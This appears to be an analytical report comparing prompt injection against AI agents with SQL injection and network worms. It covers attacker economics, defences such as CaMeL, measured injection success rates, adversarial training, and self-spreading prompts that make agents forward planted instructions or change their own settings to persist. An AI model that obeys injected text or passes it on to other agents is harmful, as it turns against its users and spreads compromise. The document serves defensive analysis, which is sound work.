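The argument so far depends on new attacks being expensive, and AI is making many of them cheaper. If AI cut the cost in the example from $30,000 to $3,000, the group would get its money back in a little over five months, even with income falling by a fifth each month. In Allodi and colleagues' model, as the fixed cost approaches zero, an attacker may add a new exploit at any time, even one that reaches few new machines.

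*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that a shortage of skilled people has limited attacks more than a shortage of vulnerable targets. Many companies with weak security have escaped harm because nobody bothered to attack them. In one British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. If models do the work of skilled attackers, companies with weak security become worth attacking.

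In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every run, at a median cost of $168 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The model's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave it some help. Criminals can't easily get the best models without safeguards, but they can download open-weight models and run them on their own machines. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best models on cyber tasks by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, though that finding predates the largest recent jumps in ability.

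At least one criminal group has tried to use AI to build a mass attack. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a patch exists. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, and its code included a severity score that the model had made up. The group planned to use the exploit widely, but Google found it first. The group's mistakes had probably interfered with it anyway.

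Attackers also start exploiting new flaws much sooner than they used to. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, tracks the average time between a patch's release and the first known exploitation of the flaw. A negative number means exploitation came before the patch.

| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
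| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

The figures up to 2023 appear in SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* and in Information Security Buzz. The later figures appear in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

This does not directly contradict the work-averse model, because the two measure different things. Mandiant measures the time until anyone exploits a flaw, while Symantec's records show how long mass attackers took to replace one exploit with another. A few spies with zero-days can lower Mandiant's average even if mass attackers don't change. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives the −7 figure in a passage about espionage groups that attack routers and similar devices. Zero-days' share of exploited flaws also rose from 62% in 2021–22 to 70% in 2023, which would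 lower the average even if nobody had become faster. But Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that attackers were also getting faster at exploiting flaws that already had patches.

Mandiant's average also leaves out every flaw that nobody exploited. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, compared 248,176 published vulnerabilities with the 1,656 in the US government's catalogue of exploited ones, about 0.7% as many. CPO Magazine, reporting on Mandiant's 2023 data, gives reasons similar to those of Allodi and colleagues: some flaws are hard to exploit, and others are worth too little for experienced attackers to hurry.

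Heaton found a median of 272 days between a flaw's publication and its listing as exploited, and only 23% of flaws were listed within a week. By contrast, Pogorelec (2026) reports data from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026, in which 71% of vulnerability exploitation started within a week of disclosure. Much of the difference is probably due to the catalogue Heaton used, which began only in November 2021 and so lists every older flaw late. Rapid7's figure is the better guide to how fast attackers move now. Rapid7 (2026) also counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Attackers are still selective, but they are picking up new exploits faster than the 800-day figure from the early 2010s suggests.

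It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. The average had fallen from 63 days to 32 by 2022, before capable AI models were widely available. Kutscher says Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. But by September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had found that AI was measurably changing how fast vulnerabilities were discovered and exploited.

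Making attacks cheaper may not lead criminals to adopt new kinds of attack. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, expects most criminals to get AI through packaged services and use it to speed up what they already do. If AI makes ordinary phishing cheaper too, they may have little more reason to switch than before.

Low income may be a bigger obstacle to attacks on agents than high cost. Anyone can write a crude injection in a few minutes, and people have had almost four years to do so. If the model is right, these attacks earn too little because too few agents follow injected instructions, too few of those can reach anything valuable, or the attacker can't turn the result into money. Falling costs would matter most for elaborate attacks like EchoLeak. For crude attacks, growth in the number of agents that can make payments without approval would be a better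 warning sign.

### Attackers with chosen targets

The model doesn't apply to an intelligence service that wants one minister's email. The service gains nothing from a million other vulnerable machines, and it may pay for an exploit that works only once. Allodi and colleagues exclude such attackers, who account for a small share of attacks but can afford zero-days and study a target carefully. The model doesn't fit researchers either, since they need new attacks to publish.

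Some criminals choose their targets too. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, email phishing had fallen to 6% of intrusions, while telephone phishing had risen to 11%. Phoning takes a person's time for every victim, so it scales badly, but it can be profitable when the victim is a large company. Kutscher attributes the change to better automated defences against email, which would make it a case of displacement.

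The first serious attacks on agents could therefore come from people with one target in mind. A spy could send an EchoLeak-style email to a single ministry years before the method became profitable for mass attackers, and the public might never hear of it. Once an exploit becomes known, other groups can use it too. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before there was a patch, and three more did so afterwards. One group seeking money used SharePoint flaws to install ransomware.

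## SQL injection: a new interface that mixed commands with data

SQL injection is the obvious first comparison for attacks on agents. Willison named prompt injection after it, and both attacks turn a stranger's text into a command. Developers had a complete fix for SQL injection almost from the start, but many websites did not use it for years.

### The attack and its fix

Suppose a company's website lets visitors look up a phone number by name. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases. The website's program has a half-written command and pastes the visitor's text between two quotation marks. If the visitor types Maria, the database receives

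`SELECT phone FROM phonebook WHERE name = 'Maria'`

and returns Maria's number. Only the quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends. A visitor called O'Brien would break the search by accident. The database would take the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark, look for someone called O, and try to run the rest of the name as part of the command. "Brien" means nothing in SQL, so O'Brien would get an error message. An attacker instead types something that does mean something in SQL, and the database runs it with the website's own permissions. As David C notes, that can be enough to copy or change the whole database.

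A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the name separately. The program first sends

`SELECT phone FROM phonebook WHERE name = ?`

and the database works out what the command does before it has received any name. When the name arrives, the database only compares it with the names in the phone book. O'Brien gets a number, and an attacker who types a command learns that nobody has that name.

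### From first description to mass attacks

*NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* by rain.forest.puppy, published in the hacker magazine Phrack on 25 December 1998, is the usual candidate for the first public description of SQL injection. It also used a phone book as an example. A colleague of rain.forest.puppy had reported the flaw to Microsoft, which replied that it wasn't a problem.

The article already contained the fix in substance, which was to keep fixed commands in the database and pass the visitor's text to them as parameters. It also covered an easier defence, cleaning up the visitor's text, and showed how it could fail. One Microsoft tool doubled every apostrophe so that the database would treat it as part of the text. This protected searches by name, but a search by phone number has no quotation marks around the number, so an attacker could add a command without an apostrophe.

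In *How I hacked PacketStorm* (2000), the same author described using SQL to attack a security website through its forum software. In *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages* (2001), Litchfield called such flaws "all too common" and blamed developers who didn't understand the problem or had never heard of it.

The large thefts and automated mass attacks associated with SQL injection came later, around 2007 and 2008. That makes the adoption lag about nine years, although the end date is approximate. David C puts the peak of the attacks at around 2010, and mass use must have started before then, so the lag can hardly have been longer than twelve years. It would be shorter if criminals had used the technique widely before anyone reported it.

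The response lag is even less certain, because no single company could turn on a fix for everyone. David C writes that a decade of compromises and data leaks led to better defaults, and that the flaw is now rare in websites. The lag was two or three years if he means the decade before the peak, or about twelve if he means the decade after it. The longer figure seems more likely, because he also says that few websites had dealt with the risk by around 2010.

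David C gives no counts, so his claim of a decline is based on his judgement. Counts can also mislead, because the number of published flaws rises when more researchers look for them, and automated tools can multiply attempted attacks even while fewer sites are vulnerable.

The fix was known but spread slowly. A website that pastes text into its commands works well for nearly every visitor, so a developer who has never heard of the attack has no reason to change it. Even after learning of it, developers have to find and rewrite each unsafe query on each site.

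The main cause of the shift was a new interface. A company's own staff had been the main users of its database, but a website let anyone send input to it. The timing fits, since SQL had become a core part of many websites by the time the attacks peaked. However, by 2001 the technique was already public and vulnerable sites were common, so the interface doesn't explain the whole delay. Attackers may have waited until enough sites held something worth stealing, as the work-averse model would predict.

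### Why a model has no parameterised query

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in 2023 that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). By December 2025, David C was calling the comparison dangerous.

He argues that parameterised queries work because a database already handles commands and data differently, and the queries enforce that difference. Related attacks have similar fixes. For example, some ARM processors label memory by its purpose and enforce the labels. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no difference between commands and data for a fix to enforce.

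Developers can mark outside text as data, scan it for injections, or train a model to put its user's instructions first. David C sees all three as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

Brodt and colleagues describe two more differences. First, a database gives the same result whenever it runs the same command on the same data, whereas a model may follow an injected instruction on one run and not on the next. A developer can therefore confirm that a query is safe, but can only estimate how often a model will fail. Second, SQL injection mostly harms the database, while a prompt injection can use anything the application can access.

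David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into misusing its permissions by someone who has fewer. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he expects models to stay confusable. He therefore recommends limiting the damage by giving an agent no more permissions than a stranger has while it reads that stranger's email. If the remaining risk is still too high, a model may be unsuitable for the task.

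### Separating commands from data outside the model

This argument is convincing for a model on its own, but an agent also includes ordinary software, which can keep commands and data apart even if the model can't. David C himself recommends this approach.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs. In the strictest, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer service agent built this way might send a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the password page, and text planted in the company's data could not make it do anything else.

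A looser design has the agent commit to a plan before it reads any outside text. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, it plans to read the calendar and email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add another recipient, but it can still change the email's contents.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, goes further by using two models. A planning model would receive Maria's request about the Lisbon office but none of her mail. It would write a short program to fetch the messages, find the question, look up the closing time and reply to the sender. A second model, which has no tools, would read the messages and extract the values the program needs. The program acts like the command in a parameterised query, and the values are its parameters.

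Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from, so developers can add policies such as never sending private data to an unknown address. Maria's agent would need such a policy because the reply address comes from her mailbox, where an attacker could try to supply it.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL without such policies in systems where one agent gives work to others. One of the researchers had also helped create CaMeL. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. CaMeL reduced the rate for GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The attacks were fixed in advance, so GPT-5.5 might do worse against an attacker who adapts.

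Every attack that still succeeded worked the same way. One agent correctly treated a web page as data, but then copied text from it into a request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as instructions from its user. The researchers then put the instruction in one field and the outside text in another, much like a parameterised query between agents, and no attack succeeded after that.

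CaMeL also made the agents substantially less useful, although the strongest models lost less. Most failures came from tasks where the agent found partway through that it needed an extra step, which its fixed program didn't allow.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that all require such changes of plan. The table shows results for agents based on GPT-4o.

| Defence | Method | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
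|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 55% | 28% |
| PromptGuard2 | Discards text that looks like an injection | 60% | 27% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspected injections | 10% | 2% |
| Progent | Adjusts the agent's permissions as it works | 7% | 2% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks any changes to the plan | 30% | 1% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the program before reading outside text | 0% | 0% |

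CaMeL's perfect security score means little here, since an agent that completes no tasks is easy to protect. Its usefulness score is also an unfair guide to ordinary work, because the test includes only tasks that don't suit it. In AgentDojo, the older test set on which CaMeL had done well, only 6 of 97 tasks require a change of plan. Li and some of the other researchers also built two of the competing defences, PIGuard and DRIFT.

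Real work probably falls between the two test sets. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that agents often need to change their plans, since even a missing piece of software can make a fixed plan fail. They accept that allowing changes lets outside text influence the plan again. They propose having a model approve each change after seeing only a short, structured description of it, so that an attacker has less room to manipulate the decision.

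*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. With CaMeL's policy checks on, every attack failed, but the agent lost most of its usefulness. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. In another test, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file told it to do, which removed the separation between commands and data.

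That last case points to a difference David C doesn't stress. A phone book never needs to take commands from the name field, so using a parameterised query doesn't make it less useful. But people often want agents to act on outside text, such as a request to log in at a checkout page or a list of jobs from a colleague. Separating commands from data can't establish which of these the user would approve.

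### How often agents still obey injected text

Measured success rates range from under 1% to 99%, largely because the tests ask different questions.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and keep the agent's reply from revealing it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Competitors could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so they had an easier job than most real attackers.

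A low rate per attempt gives limited protection against persistence. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, an attacker making 150 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.995^150 ≈ 53%.

Real attempts aren't independent, since some situations are much harder to attack than others and attackers learn from their failures.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested attacker persistence directly in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. Sixteen AI agents worked in eight teams, shared notes and made as many as 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent was booking a tutoring session, and the injection was meant to make it record fake health readings.

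With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the most resistant target was Gemini 4 Argon itself. It resisted all of the first 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios, and every attempt in 66%. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted every attempt in only 10% of scenarios, and three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash) did so in 1% each.

Results depended heavily on the attacker's strength. The older Gemini Flash models failed to break Gemini 4 Argon in 150 attempts. Attacks people wrote for the competition also succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. A model's good results against last year's attacks are therefore weak evidence that it will withstand next year's.

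These figures don't measure theft, because the injected actions were harmless, and a model might obey those more readily than a request to send out passwords. The researchers had also switched off the filters that normally surround the Gemini models. In a smaller test with filters on, GLM-5.3 still succeeded against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, using up to 25 attempts in each. That result matters because criminals can download GLM-5.3. They could also test attacks on their own copy of a product and send victims only the ones that worked.

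Injections also worked often in other tests. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks compromised agents in 19.6% of runs on average, with rates of 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.9% for a small Gemini model. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), coding agents that controlled robots followed injected instructions in 82% to 91% of cases, even with GPT-6 Astra. Those percentages match nine and ten successes out of eleven, so the test may have been small, but the result suggests that a model's resistance in familiar tasks may not carry over when developers connect it to something new.

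### Training on more attacks

Developers often harden a model by collecting attacks that work and training the model to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that a larger collection can produce a weaker defence. The researchers used two automated attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool, PISmith, found 7,132 working attacks, and the other, RL-Hammer, found 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection and then tried three kinds of attack that neither copy had seen. The most effective kind hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the other copy in 27.5%.

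The comparison is between two trained models, so it doesn't show that training made an agent easier to hijack than leaving it untrained. It is also small, since the percentages represent 19 and 11 tasks out of 40. Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had already worked on the untrained model. The larger collection did worse in three of four comparisons, but two of those three had gaps of only one or two tasks. Those two also used a different model, for which the collections were almost the same size.

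The explanation from He and colleagues is more persuasive than their headline result. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it keeps rewording that trick. The model then learns to resist a few tricks very thoroughly. When the researchers rewarded their own attack tool for finding different tricks, attacks on the models they trained succeeded in at most 10% of the same 40 tasks, even when the attackers kept adapting. The Microsoft tool that doubled apostrophes had a similar weakness, since it blocked one route of attack and left another open.

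### What carries over to agents

Some deployed AI agents will probably be slow to get fixed too. Hosted agents may be an exception, because one update reaches every user. But many businesses build their own agents, and people who have downloaded open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could keep running them long after developers learn to make models more resistant. As with the old websites, each owner has to learn about the problem and then fix it.

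A complete fix carries over only to agents with narrow jobs. A customer service agent that chooses from five safe actions can be as secure against planted text as a parameterised query. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. Maria's agent is useful because it can read a message and decide what to do next, and CaMeL protects it by taking away part of that ability. Its developers will have to decide how much usefulness to give up, a choice that developers didn't face with parameterised queries. Many will probably give up less than security requires, so some general-purpose agents are likely to remain open to injection even after the best defences are widely known.

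## Network worms: what connected and uniform machines allowed

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. After the first few infections, the victims' computers spread it, whereas an attacker using SQL injection had to send something to every website they wanted to break into. Planted text could spread between AI agents in the same way if each agent that obeyed it also passed it on. The first famous worm appeared in 1988, but the big outbreaks came only between 2001 and 2004, and large worms then became rare.

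### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the Internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers, mainly at research institutions. According to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), an investigation by the US Congress's auditors, the worm spread by exploiting flaws in two common programs, guessing passwords, and using lists of trusted machines. Users kept these lists so that they could move between computers without typing a password each time, and the worm could use them in the same way.

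Press reports put the number of infected computers at about 6,000. That figure reportedly came from taking MIT's estimate that 10% of its own machines were infected and applying it to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users at other sites thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

About three-quarters of the computers on the Internet ran some version of the Unix operating system, but the worm infected only two makes, Sun and VAX. Eichin and Rochlis (1989) explain in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that people noticed the worm so quickly because copies piled up on infected machines and slowed them down. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but the check often failed.

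University experts removed the worm from most sites within two days. Some operators had shut off their mail to keep it out, which delayed important messages about the worm by up to 20 hours. More than a month later, several vendors reportedly still had not supplied fixes for the two flaws.

### Code Red and Slammer

Code Red attacked web servers running Microsoft's IIS software through a flaw that a security company had published less than a month before. The first version appeared on 13 July 2001 but hardly spread because a programming mistake made every copy try the same addresses in the same order. Six days later someone released a version without the mistake. It infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, according to CAIDA (2001), a research group that measures Internet traffic.

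Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted a simple model to the outbreak. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and *K* the number of new victims that each infected machine finds per hour at the start. The infected share then grows at the rate

d*a*/d*t* = *K* × *a* × (1 − *a*).

Early on, *a* is close to zero and growth is exponential. Later, most of the worm's attempts reach machines it has already infected. Staniford and colleagues estimated *K* at 1.8, which implies that the number of infected machines doubled about every 23 minutes early on. The worm switched itself off at midnight and started again on 1 August, when *K* was about 0.7. The code was the same, so the researchers concluded that owners had since fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines.

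*K* depends on how quickly each infected machine tries addresses and on the fraction of those addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. Code Red picked addresses at random from about 4.3 billion, and roughly one in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine. A *K* of 1.8 therefore corresponds to about six attempts per second from each infected machine. If only 6,000 machines had been vulnerable, the same worm would have doubled about once a day, and people would have had time to stop it.

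Slammer, which struck on 25 January 2003, searched far faster. It attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software and fitted into a single small packet, so it could send itself to an address without waiting for a reply. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that each infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses per second. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

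| Worm | Year | Computers infected | Published doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | 1988 | 1,000 to 6,000 | Not measured |
| Code Red | 2001 | More than 359,000 | 37 minutes |
| Slammer | 2003 | At least 75,000 | 8.5 seconds |

The doubling times are less exact than they look. Moore and colleagues give 37 minutes for Code Red, while the model from Staniford and colleagues gives 23. Part of the gap may come from how the doubling time was calculated. For Slammer, Moore and colleagues divide a minute by seven, the number of new infections per machine per minute, to get a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. This leaves out infections spread by newly infected machines, and including them gives about six seconds. For Code Red, at 1.8 new infections per machine per hour, the same division gives 33 minutes, which is close to the published 37.

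Slammer carried no instructions to steal or destroy anything, but its traffic alone caused cancelled flights and cash machine failures. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it also disrupted data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Many network operators began to block it within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months before the outbreak.

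### Why large worms came late and then declined

The adoption lag was twelve years and eight months if the Morris worm was the first public demonstration and Code Red the first mass malicious use. The Morris worm could itself count as mass use, because it may have infected a tenth of the Internet, but it destroyed no data, and nobody built a criminal method on it for years.

The usual explanation is that the Internet first had to grow. It had about 60,000 computers in 1988, while in 2001 Code Red infected six times that many running one vulnerable product, Microsoft's IIS web server. Uniform software mattered as much as size, since an exploit for IIS did not work on other software. Staniford and colleagues expected worm writers to concentrate on widely used services for this reason. The machines also had to be reachable. Many home computers in the 1990s connected by telephone for only an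 hour or two at a time, whereas web servers and computers with broadband stayed online.

This explains why Code Red could spread so fast, but it doesn't explain the whole delay. The Morris worm had spread on a sparse network by reading the lists of other computers that each machine kept, instead of searching at random. A similar worm could have worked in the mid-1990s, so attackers probably also lacked a reason to write one. None of the three worms earned its author any money. The work-averse model would predict few worms when there is no money in writing them, even on a network that suited them.

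In August 2004, Microsoft's Service Pack 2 for Windows XP turned on the built-in firewall by default. A firewall blocks connections that the user's programs haven't requested, so it could keep a worm from reaching a computer that had a flaw. This response came about three years after Code Red. Patches had existed all along, but each owner had to install them.

Attackers' aims were changing in the same period. Criminals had begun to use hijacked computers to send spam and steal bank passwords, and they made more money the longer the owners didn't notice. A worm that fills the world's networks in ten minutes attracts too much attention for that purpose. The firewall and this change in aims came so close together that we can't tell from the timing which did more to make worms rare. The decline also had exceptions, notably Conficker, which infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008.

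WannaCry and NotPetya, the two famous returns of the network worm in 2017, fit both explanations. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) notes that WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and that NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage. Both did much of their harm inside organisations, where computers accept many connections from each other and a firewall at the network's edge gives little protection. Neither needed to stay hidden, because WannaCry demanded a ransom, which works only if the victim notices, and NotPetya destroyed data. A patch for the flaw they both exploited had been available for months.

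### The spread threshold

Suppose an email contains an instruction that makes Maria's agent forward it to everyone she writes to. Whether it dies out or keeps growing depends mainly on a single number, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number:

*R* = *c* × *p*.

Here *c* is the number of other agents that each infected agent contacts before someone stops it, and *p* is the chance that each of those agents obeys the text and passes it on. *R* is the average number of new infections that each infection causes. The outbreak can grow if *R* is above one and shrinks if it is below one.

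The only large set of compliance rates for injections found on real web pages comes from the study by Khodayari and colleagues described earlier. The table shows how many agents each infected agent would have to reach if those rates applied to a worm.

| What the model received | Share of injections followed | Contacts needed for growth |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, small models only | 8% | More than 12.5 |
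| Plain text, all 13 models | 3.9% | More than about 26 |
| The page's code, or a snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | More than about 91 |
| The server's full response | 0.2% | More than 500 |

Contacts count toward *R* only if they have agents that read the message. Suppose Maria writes to 200 people, and one in ten has an agent that reads new mail unprompted. Her agent can infect at most 20 others. At a success rate of 8%, *R* would be 1.6 and the text would spread. At 1.1%, *R* would be 0.22, and nearly half her contacts would need such agents for it to reach 1. At 0.2%, the text would die out even if all 200 had them.

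These rates could be far too low for a real worm. Most of the injections were crude, and a worm's author would test many versions and release the best. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), a small model followed 150 of 600 injections (25%) that researchers had written for the purpose, which would put the threshold at four contacts. The 0.2% figure is also more reassuring than it should be. Khodayari and colleagues report that about a quarter of the attempts with full server responses ended in an error, which doesn't show that the model resisted the injection.

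The rates could be too high in other respects. An agent can follow an instruction to write nonsense in a summary in one step, but to spread a worm it has to obey the text, copy it accurately enough that it works again, and send it to someone. Maria's agent might also need her approval before it sends anything. The public competition described earlier did test agents with tools, and its success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% would put the threshold between about 12 and 200 contacts.

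An average success rate also doesn't show which agents are vulnerable. Suppose a text works 80% of the time on one model, which a tenth of all agents use, and never on any other. The average is 8%. If each agent contacts ten others at random, *R* is 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. But colleagues often use the same product because their employer bought it. If every agent in a company uses the vulnerable model and contacts ten others there, *R* is 8. The worm could then spread through one company after another, even though the average for all agents suggests it should die out.

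Even an outbreak that shrinks can be useful to an attacker. When *R* is 0.8, each agent the attacker infects directly leads to five infections on average, including its own. A mass attacker who can already hijack 10,000 agents would therefore get 50,000.

### Prompts that copy themselves

After Morris II spread between email assistants in March 2024, researchers built several more self-spreading prompts. Later that year, Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* described prompts that copied themselves between agents working together in a simulation, even when the agents didn't share all their messages. If Morris II counts as the first demonstration, the adoption lag for self-spreading prompts had reached two years and nine months by December 2026 and had not yet ended.

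In August 2025, Johann Rehberger published *AgentHopper* on Embrace The Red, demonstrating an attack that spread between coding assistants through shared code. It could infect four products, but different agents needed different exploits, according to heise online's *39C3*. Rehberger put all the exploits into one text, with conditions that selected the right one for each agent. The vendors had fixed all the flaws it used by the time he published. The security company HiddenLayer demonstrated another self-spreading prompt for coding assistants, called CopyPasta.

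*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a more worrying test on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to chat services. OpenClaw has more than 40,000 active installations. The researchers ran the unmodified software on an isolated network with five different models and tried to infect agents through web pages, add-ons and direct messages. They succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. The worm survived restarts and spread through as many as five agents in a row. An adapted version worked at similar rates on Hermes, an independently developed agent.

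At a 63% success rate, an infected agent would need to reach only two others for the worm to grow. A single message would probably succeed less often, since the researchers allowed repeated attempts and follow-up messages to persuade a reluctant agent. The worm's spread was also limited because agents that had to retype its text gradually changed it until it stopped working. The add-on route avoided this problem because each agent fetched the same file, and it succeeded 82% of the time. Worms that spread through ordinary software packages have the same advantage.

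Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues found much weaker spread in *Mind Viruses* (2026). They placed six agents in a shared coding project and gave one of them a belief to promote, such as a love of whales or the view that AI should dominate people. A language model rewrote that agent's instructions over several rounds, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best. The belief in AI supremacy spread to agents using DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but not to those using GPT-5.4 or two Claude models. The harmless beliefs spread more widely. Adding a short warning to an agent's instructions made it almost immune.

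In most of these tests the first agent could message all the others, so a high infection count may show only that the first agent was persuasive. A better test of a worm is whether its victims infect others. When the researchers let the first agent reach only one teammate, the belief seldom spread beyond that teammate. However, they had selected the instructions for success in the fully connected group. Selecting them for survival over several steps might have produced something that spread better. The first version of Code Red also barely spread, and someone corrected it in less than a week.

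Papadopoulos and colleagues call the threat "real but currently limited". That description seems right for persuasion between agents, but it may understate the risk from attacks like AgentWorm, which also change an agent's settings so that the agent reads the planted text every time it starts.

Guan and colleagues showed in an isolated network that a worm driven by an open-weight language model can adapt its attacks to different computers.

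There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. In *We Found a Self-Replicating AI Agent Virus*, Mycel Network reports a public code project with hidden instructions that coding agents copy into whatever they write next. Ten people had bookmarked the project and one had copied it, so even if the report is accurate, it shows an attempt rather than an outbreak. By early December 2026, no public report had established that a prompt had spread widely among real users' agents.

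### The density argument

Hooked on Mnemonics' *Agentic AI Security*, a post on a security blog, argues that agents already have the trust, connections and ability to run programs that a worm needs. But it says there aren't yet enough connected agents with tools for an outbreak like the Morris worm or Slammer.

The number of agents is clearly growing, and the history supports part of the argument. But the density that matters here is how many other agents an infected agent can reach, not the worldwide total. Code Red had to find its victims by chance among billions of addresses, while a worm in an agent can read the user's address book, much as the Morris worm read lists of trusted machines. OpenClaw agents also talk in group chats and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where an infected agent may already have far more than two contacts that can read its messages. The 40,000 installations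 are fewer than the 75,000 computers that Slammer infected, but Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of 20,000 in under an hour. An agent worm would be slower, because a model has to read and write text at every step.

Differences between models are a better reason for doubt. A text that takes over one model may do nothing to another, which is why the average rate can be low. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* reports that some security experts likewise thought the Internet had become too varied for one worm to infect so many platforms, although the prosecutor in the Morris case disagreed. No worm could infect everything, but Code Red and Slammer each needed only one popular product. A few companies supply the models behind many agents, so large uniform groups of agents will probably exist too. Variety does make more work for the attacker,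 as AgentHopper's four exploits illustrate, and each exploit stops working when the vendor fixes the flaw it uses.

Permissions can stop a worm altogether. Zhang and colleagues found that running OpenClaw in its sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, blocked their attack completely. But the sandbox is optional, and none of the public configurations they examined had the necessary controls switched on. Similarly, many owners of IIS and SQL Server hadn't applied the available fixes before the worms arrived. Turning the sandbox on for everyone would protect OpenClaw roughly as Service Pack 2 protected Windows XP, but it would somewhat limit what the agents can do.

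The largest difference from 2001 is that providers can patch hosted agents centrally. A model's provider can also search the traffic it handles for text that keeps copying itself. According to heise online, Anthropic fixed a related flaw in its coding agent within two weeks of Rehberger reporting it. That is quick for a flaw nobody is exploiting, but very slow once a worm is spreading. Even a worm that doubled only once a day could grow from one agent to more than 16,000 in two weeks. Providers would need to detect and block such text automatically, or at least within hours. But central control also means that an update that accidentally makes a model more obedient would expose all its users at once.

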